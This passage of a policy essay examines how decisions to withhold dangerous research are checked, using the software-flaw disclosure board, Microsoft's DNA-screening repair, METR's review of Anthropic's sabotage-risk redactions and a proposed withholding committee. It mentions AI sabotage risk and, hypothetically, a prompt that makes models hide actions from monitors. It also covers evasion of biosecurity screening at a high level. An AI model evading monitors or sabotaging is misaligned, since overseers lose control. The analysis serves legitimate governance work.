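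The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the code's categories cleanly. If it did count as serious harm, whether OpenAI complied would depend on when the company became aware of it. A fifteen-day deadline would have expired on 6 July if counted from the visit on 21 June. If counted from when senior officials found out, it might have expired in late August or still been running when the story broke. The Commission has refused to say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. These reports go to the authorities and not to the public, so even a prompt one would not have told other AI companies what to look for.

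Employees who want to reveal something have limited legal protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. On that view, the law would not protect the three researchers for sharing information with an outside safety group, and Bullock thinks it should probably stay that way. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire them. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, but those rules also favour internal and official channels and protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

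OpenAI has an internal channel for reporting concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety and encourages staff to report a problem even if they are unsure that it amounts to misconduct. The channel is useful when managers do not know about a problem, but less so when they know and have decided not to publish, because the complaint goes to the company that made the decision.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of reform, including better protection for people who report risks and limits on confidentiality. Another is to expand legal privileges, which could let a company investigate its own failures without giving opponents evidence to use in court. If fear of lawsuits makes company lawyers wary of wide inquiries, expanded privileges might lead to more of these inquiries. But they could also give companies another legal reason to keep the results private, so lawmakers would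 need to combine them with a duty to report the basic facts.

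## Arrangements for checking a decision to withhold

A stronger check than a company's internal complaints channel needs someone outside the deciding group who can see enough of the secret to judge the decision and has some power to change it. It also needs a review date, because secrecy that made sense one year may be pointless or dangerous a few years later. Governments and companies have tried three arrangements with some of these features, and in July 2026 a researcher proposed another.

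| Arrangement | Who checks | What they see | Can they overrule? | When does the decision reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government board on software flaws | Officials from about a dozen agencies | A description of the flaw and a recommendation | Yes, by vote | Every year, or when circumstances change |
| Custody of data on AI-designed toxins | A nonprofit's expert committee | The access request | They grant or refuse access | At each request, and if the risk falls |
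| METR's check of Anthropic's redactions | An outside research group | The full report and answers to questions | No | No date set |
| Proposed committee for AI safety results | The lead researcher and independent reviewers | The case for withholding | Yes | On a set date or condition, or on appeal |

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When an American agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on people who run the software. Until the flaw is fixed, anyone else who finds it can use it against American hospitals and banks. The government decides whether to tell the maker through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which began under President Obama. The Trump administration published the rules for the process in November 2017.

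The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* favours telling a product's maker about a security flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, policing or national security. The policy also allows options between full disclosure and secrecy. The government can tell some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit its own use of the flaw, warn allies in secret, or inform the maker indirectly.

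*White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a law firm's summary, describes how the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw. An agency submits any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, with a recommendation. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to state their position. They look for a consensus, which an Equities Review Board then ratifies or puts to a vote. The board weighs the threat to people who use the software, the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police, the effect on business, and relations with other countries. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker within seven working days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If the board chooses secrecy, it must reconsider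 every year, or sooner if circumstances change.

Threatpost lists the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury, Justice, Defense and Commerce among the board's members, along with the CIA and the FBI. EPIC adds the intelligence director's office, the White House budget office and the National Security Agency (NSA). This is a better mix than on Gregory Breit's wartime uranium committee, because it includes departments with reasons to want software fixed, such as Commerce and Treasury, as well as spy agencies with reasons to want it left alone. However, software makers and hospitals have no seat. The NSA, which has an obvious interest in keeping flaws secret, also serves as the board's secretariat and produces its annual report.

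Another weakness of the process is that it covers only flaws that agencies submit, and outsiders cannot tell whether agencies submit them all. It also has no basis in law. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a critic named Wilson, who said that any administration could change the rules "with the stroke of a pen". Senators from both parties had introduced a bill that May to write the process into law.

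Few figures are public. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had told makers or the public about 39 flaws in 2023, and that ten of these had been through the process in earlier years. If so, reconsideration sometimes changes the result. But the figures did not include how many flaws the government had kept secret, so nobody outside it can work out how often it chooses secrecy.

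### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA program for breaking into computers through a flaw in how Windows shares files. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had obtained its tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread, locking files and demanding payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts.

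The rules came out six months later, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the government's hoarding of such tools. If the rules had applied from the start, the board would have reconsidered EternalBlue about five times. It might still have kept the flaw secret each time, because the intelligence it produced was, according to former officials, extraordinarily good. Yearly reviews make a board reconsider its decision, but they don't supply new evidence. To decide differently, the board would have needed to know that the NSA could not keep its own tools safe.

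Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months, so the NSA's secrecy was not the only cause. An earlier warning would still have helped, because over five years many more people would have installed the patch or replaced their computers.

The formula at the start compared withholding with publication, which tells attackers as well as defenders. Telling only the maker is much safer, so the main cost of disclosure is lost intelligence. Keeping a flaw for another year is worthwhile only if:

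V > (r + l) × D

Here V is the value of a year's intelligence, D is the damage if attackers get the flaw, r is the yearly chance that someone hostile finds it independently, and l is the chance that it leaks or is stolen. If D is 100 and l is 2%, V must exceed 7.7 to justify withholding the flaw when r is 5.7%, or 22 when r is 20%. Researchers published estimates close to both values of r in 2017.

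### How often others find the same flaw

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a policy research institute, obtained data on about 200 exploits that a private group had built for flaws nobody had made public. They estimated that after a year, outsiders would have found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile like this. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 known flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people or groups within a year.

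These studies measured different things. RAND's exploits came from specialists who had an interest in flaws that would stay hidden. Herr and colleagues used public bug reports, which come from many people searching the same popular programs with similar tools, often for a reward. A spy agency's collection probably looks more like RAND's. But RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed any flaw that another government found and also kept secret. Those are the rediscoveries a spy agency should worry about most, and because RAND would have missed them, the true rate for the agency's collection may be well above 5.7%.

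The difference grows with time. If the chance stayed the same every year, others would find 25% of the flaws within five years at RAND's rate (1 − 0.943^5), and between 56% and 67% at the rates from Herr and colleagues. Neither study covered theft, which ended the secrecy of EternalBlue.

Both estimates also cover a period when people did most of the searching. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the security company Mandiant reported in August 2026 that its AI system had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days while responding to a single incident. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher has found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without a company monitoring its use. Searching has become much easier, and more people can do it, so rediscovery has probably become more common. People using similar models may also tend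 to find the same things, as several groups seem to have done with HAWK in July.

But if software contains an enormous number of flaws, two searchers may seldom find the same one, however fast they work. Companies could measure the overlap by comparing their lists. Suppose one model finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 150, with 30 in common. The second model has rediscovered 15% of the flaws the first one found. If the two searched independently, the program contains about 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 flaws. If similar models tend to notice the same flaws, the real total is higher.

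A yearly review could now be too slow. If others had a 10% chance of finding a given flaw each month, they would have a 72% chance of finding it before the first yearly review, compared with 27% if the board met again after three months. Agencies could also run the best downloadable models on their own computers to search the affected software, and tell its maker about any secret flaw the models find. These tests would give the board some new evidence at each review.

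### Microsoft's repair of DNA screening

Scientists who want to test a protein usually order the DNA for it from a company that makes DNA. These companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to rewrite ricin, a plant toxin. The new versions had different sequences but, according to computer predictions, much the same shape, so some might still have been poisonous. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates their internal report to 27 October 2023. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested their screening on the rewritten toxins. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of the toxins got through.

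Horvitz and Wittmann shared the result with a few trusted people, some of them in government, and formed a closed group to repair the software. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that all the major screening programs had a first patch within a week or two. To test whether patches that caught ricin would also catch other proteins, the group then rewrote 72 proteins, including controlled toxins and parts of viruses. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the whole repair took ten months. The group told the rest of the industry in about July 2024, posted a preprint in December and published in *Science* in October 2025.

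Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the screening programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the roughly 76,000 rewritten ones. After the patches, they missed about 3%. An attacker who could try thousands of designs might still find one that got through, but that design would also have to work as a poison.

In this case, unlike that of the bird flu papers, a few software makers could fix the problem for everybody before the public heard of it, so publication did little harm. The repair may also have been easier to keep quiet because few people had to act and they had every reason to cooperate. However, DNA companies outside the group went about nine months without a warning. If the major programs really had a patch within two weeks, telling those companies sooner that they needed an update might have carried little risk.

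### Access through a custodian

Deciding what to publish took 18 months to two years by Wittmann's account, much longer than fixing the software. Some experts wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others wanted the details kept secret. The journal's reviewers then asked for sensitive material that the team had left out.

The team gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the team considered how much work each item would save an attacker compared with building everything from the public tools. It sorted the risky items into three tiers. The first contains the rewritten sequences, which would save an attacker some effort. The second also shows which sequences the screening programs caught and which they missed. The third contains the code that produced the sequences.

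According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and an expert committee reviews the request. Those who get access sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian says the committee should normally approve requests. It looks for reasons to refuse, but doesn't automatically reject applicants without an institution if they can explain why they have none. Anyone it turns down gets a list of reasons and can reply. IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and the scheme provides for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the scheme running.

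The biosecurity board wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2012. In this case, the custodian seems to have led to more openness. Alexanian says the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out, and that readers found the argument more convincing with real data. Without IBBIS, the researchers would probably have had to leave more out of the paper or give up publishing it in *Science*.

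The arrangement is less independent than it might seem. Alexanian co-wrote the paper with several people who work for companies that make or use the screening software. A critic who thinks the software performs worse than the paper reports must ask IBBIS, a nonprofit that helped write the paper, for the data. IBBIS has an interest in making the scheme look fair and promises to give reasons for every refusal, but it would be better if applicants could appeal to someone outside the project. Outsiders could also judge the scheme more easily if IBBIS published how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long the rest wait.

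The team has continued to test whether its fears are justified. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could get past the patched software by ordering a rewritten gene in small pieces. Two of the four programs reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and newer versions of the other two did better than before. Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current AI tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and differs enough to escape the patched software.

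The original danger may therefore have been smaller than it looked in 2023. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. Both points support having a custodian who can release the data later. But Wittmann and colleagues warn that better design tools will make the current software obsolete, so the risk from the data could rise again before it falls. They have also placed the data from their new study with IBBIS.

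### METR's check of Anthropic's redactions

A company that publishes a report with passages blacked out can ask an outsider to read the full text and say whether the missing passages matter. Anthropic did this with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model acts on its own in ways that help bring about a catastrophe. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit, read the full report in February and March 2026.

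METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redactions. The reviewers considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic's interests justified the loss to the public, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of these contained none, although the passage was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to public understanding of the risk, but that some information in one of them could be released with little harm.

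This means a reader who distrusts Anthropic no longer has to wonder whether the redactions hide an admission that the model is dangerous. However, METR could not promise that the report was complete. Anthropic had privately told METR various things that appear in neither version, and METR did not check whether each omission was appropriate.

METR published some of what it had learned. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for any that rewarded seeking power. METR revealed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that a basic human review had found those no more worrying than the rest. No redaction had marked where this information was missing.

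METR's more serious criticisms concerned text that anybody could read. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon be made to replace a junior researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers when someone followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so the problem was one of presentation. A reviewer who checked only the redacted passages would have missed it.

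METR could only give an opinion and had no power to overrule Anthropic, whereas the government's classification appeals panel can release a document against an agency's wishes. Anthropic also had the right to read the review before publication, remove sensitive information and veto the whole review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed, and disclosed that it had done so. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have asked what had happened to the review. In future reviews, METR wants companies to have a say only over redactions.

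The check improved the report. Anthropic revised it after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both versions of the review, so readers can see what changed.

METR's review sets no date for looking at the five passages again. Commercial secrets about an AI model may lose most of their value within a year or two, so Anthropic could attach an expiry date to each redaction, as American officials must for most secrets. Such checks also require specific redactions to assess. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR read both the redacted and the full drafts. A later Anthropic report had no specific redactions to assess, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That could mean Anthropic had become more open or had left sensitive matters out.

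### A named committee and a public log

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a committee for every decision to withhold an AI safety result. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception. Claims that will be used to justify releasing a model or to set policy would require a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

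The committee must fill in and sign a form with five parts: who could misuse the result and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or restricted access would reduce it, how much to withhold, and when to reconsider. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log shows how much the committee has withheld, what kind of material it is, when or under what condition the decision will be reconsidered, and who signed. Anyone may challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members, or a failure to reopen the decision on time. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

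This would have helped in several of the earlier cases. Stephen Arnon would have had to name a date for reconsidering his refusal to share the botulism strain, and the CDC could have challenged it. A signed log would also have prevented the journal editors' mistake about government approval.

The proposal has gaps. For less consequential research, a company could fill the whole committee with its own staff, because the safety reviewer need only be independent of the study. It is also unclear whether one member can block a restriction by refusing to sign. If so, one member's misjudgement could lead to the release of a dangerous result, as in the unilateralist's curse, and a majority vote would be safer. Finally, the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson would not have called a meeting about their neptunium paper, because they saw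 no danger in it.

Navaie has tested the proposal's scheme for scoring published papers, but not its committee. Outside checks seem to be needed. In a pilot sample of ten AI safety papers, he found none that cited an independent test of its main claim, though one person coded the papers and the true share citing such a test could be as high as 28%.

### When the log entry reveals too much

Navaie argues that publishing the existence of a restriction and the basic reason for it lets others scrutinize the decision "without defeating the restriction itself". That is probably true of most results, but some stay secret only if nobody knows where to look. Google's quantum circuits, for example, stayed secret for about two months after the company announced that it had them.

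Suppose a laboratory finds a short piece of text that makes several companies' models hide their actions from the systems that monitor them. The log would record that the laboratory had withheld attack prompts, that it would reconsider in three months, and that a well-known specialist in monitoring had signed. These details are there to make the committee accountable, but they would also help an attacker find the attack, because they reveal that it exists, that it works through a prompt, roughly what it defeats, and how long the companies expect to need for a fix.

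The laboratory could make the entry vaguer by leaving out the subject, delaying the names, or publishing a count of restrictions every three months. A count of one in a small laboratory would still attract attention, though one more restriction among forty would not. The laboratory could also add false entries. The CIA did something similar when it withdrew harmless records along with sensitive ones, but a log with false entries would be of little use to anyone checking it.

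A sealed entry may be a better solution. The committee would write the full entry, give it to an outside custodian and publish only its hash, as Anthropic did with its reports on software flaws, so that any later change could be detected. The hash would still reveal that a secret existed, so a laboratory with few secrets might have to publish it in a batch with others.

A serious drawback of sealing is that outsiders cannot challenge a decision they know nothing about, so someone with access would have to do it for them. The custodian could let a standing reviewer read every sealed entry and order a new committee to reconsider the decision. The custodian could also open each entry automatically after a fixed time unless that committee renewed the seal. A laboratory should also have to explain which fact in the ordinary entry would help an attacker, and how. Otherwise, sealing would soon become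 the norm.

### Whether more reviewers mean more leaks

All of these arrangements require telling more people the secret, and any of those people may leak it. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking it per year, the illustrative rate used earlier, adding three reviewers to a group of ten lowers the chance of keeping the secret for a year from 82% to 77%. If the reviewers also cut the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 10%, they are worth adding unless a leak would do more than twice as much harm as a wrong decision.

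People also differ in how much risk they add. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the DNA group reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Jacob Beal, who helped write the patches, said there was no point in putting up a door behind someone "already in the room". Such people could work out most of the secret themselves, and they are often the best judges of it. But they tend to share the group's training and assumptions, so a panel also needs someone from outside the field.

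Reviewers seldom need to see all the dangerous material. The government's board can judge a software flaw from a description of it, the number of people who use the software and the agency's reasons for wanting to keep the flaw secret. It doesn't need working tools like the NSA ones that the Shadow Brokers published. METR judged Anthropic's redactions without access to the model's weights. A reviewer who never receives the exploit or the weights cannot leak them, although a description of a flaw may be enough for a skilled attacker to exploit it.

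Reviewers may also be less likely to leak if they can force a vote or appeal to a new panel. Without such powers, a reviewer who thinks a secret is needless may decide to release it alone, as in the unilateralist's curse. The government's board gives its members a vote. METR's reviewers had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and if Anthropic had used its veto, they would have had nobody to appeal to.
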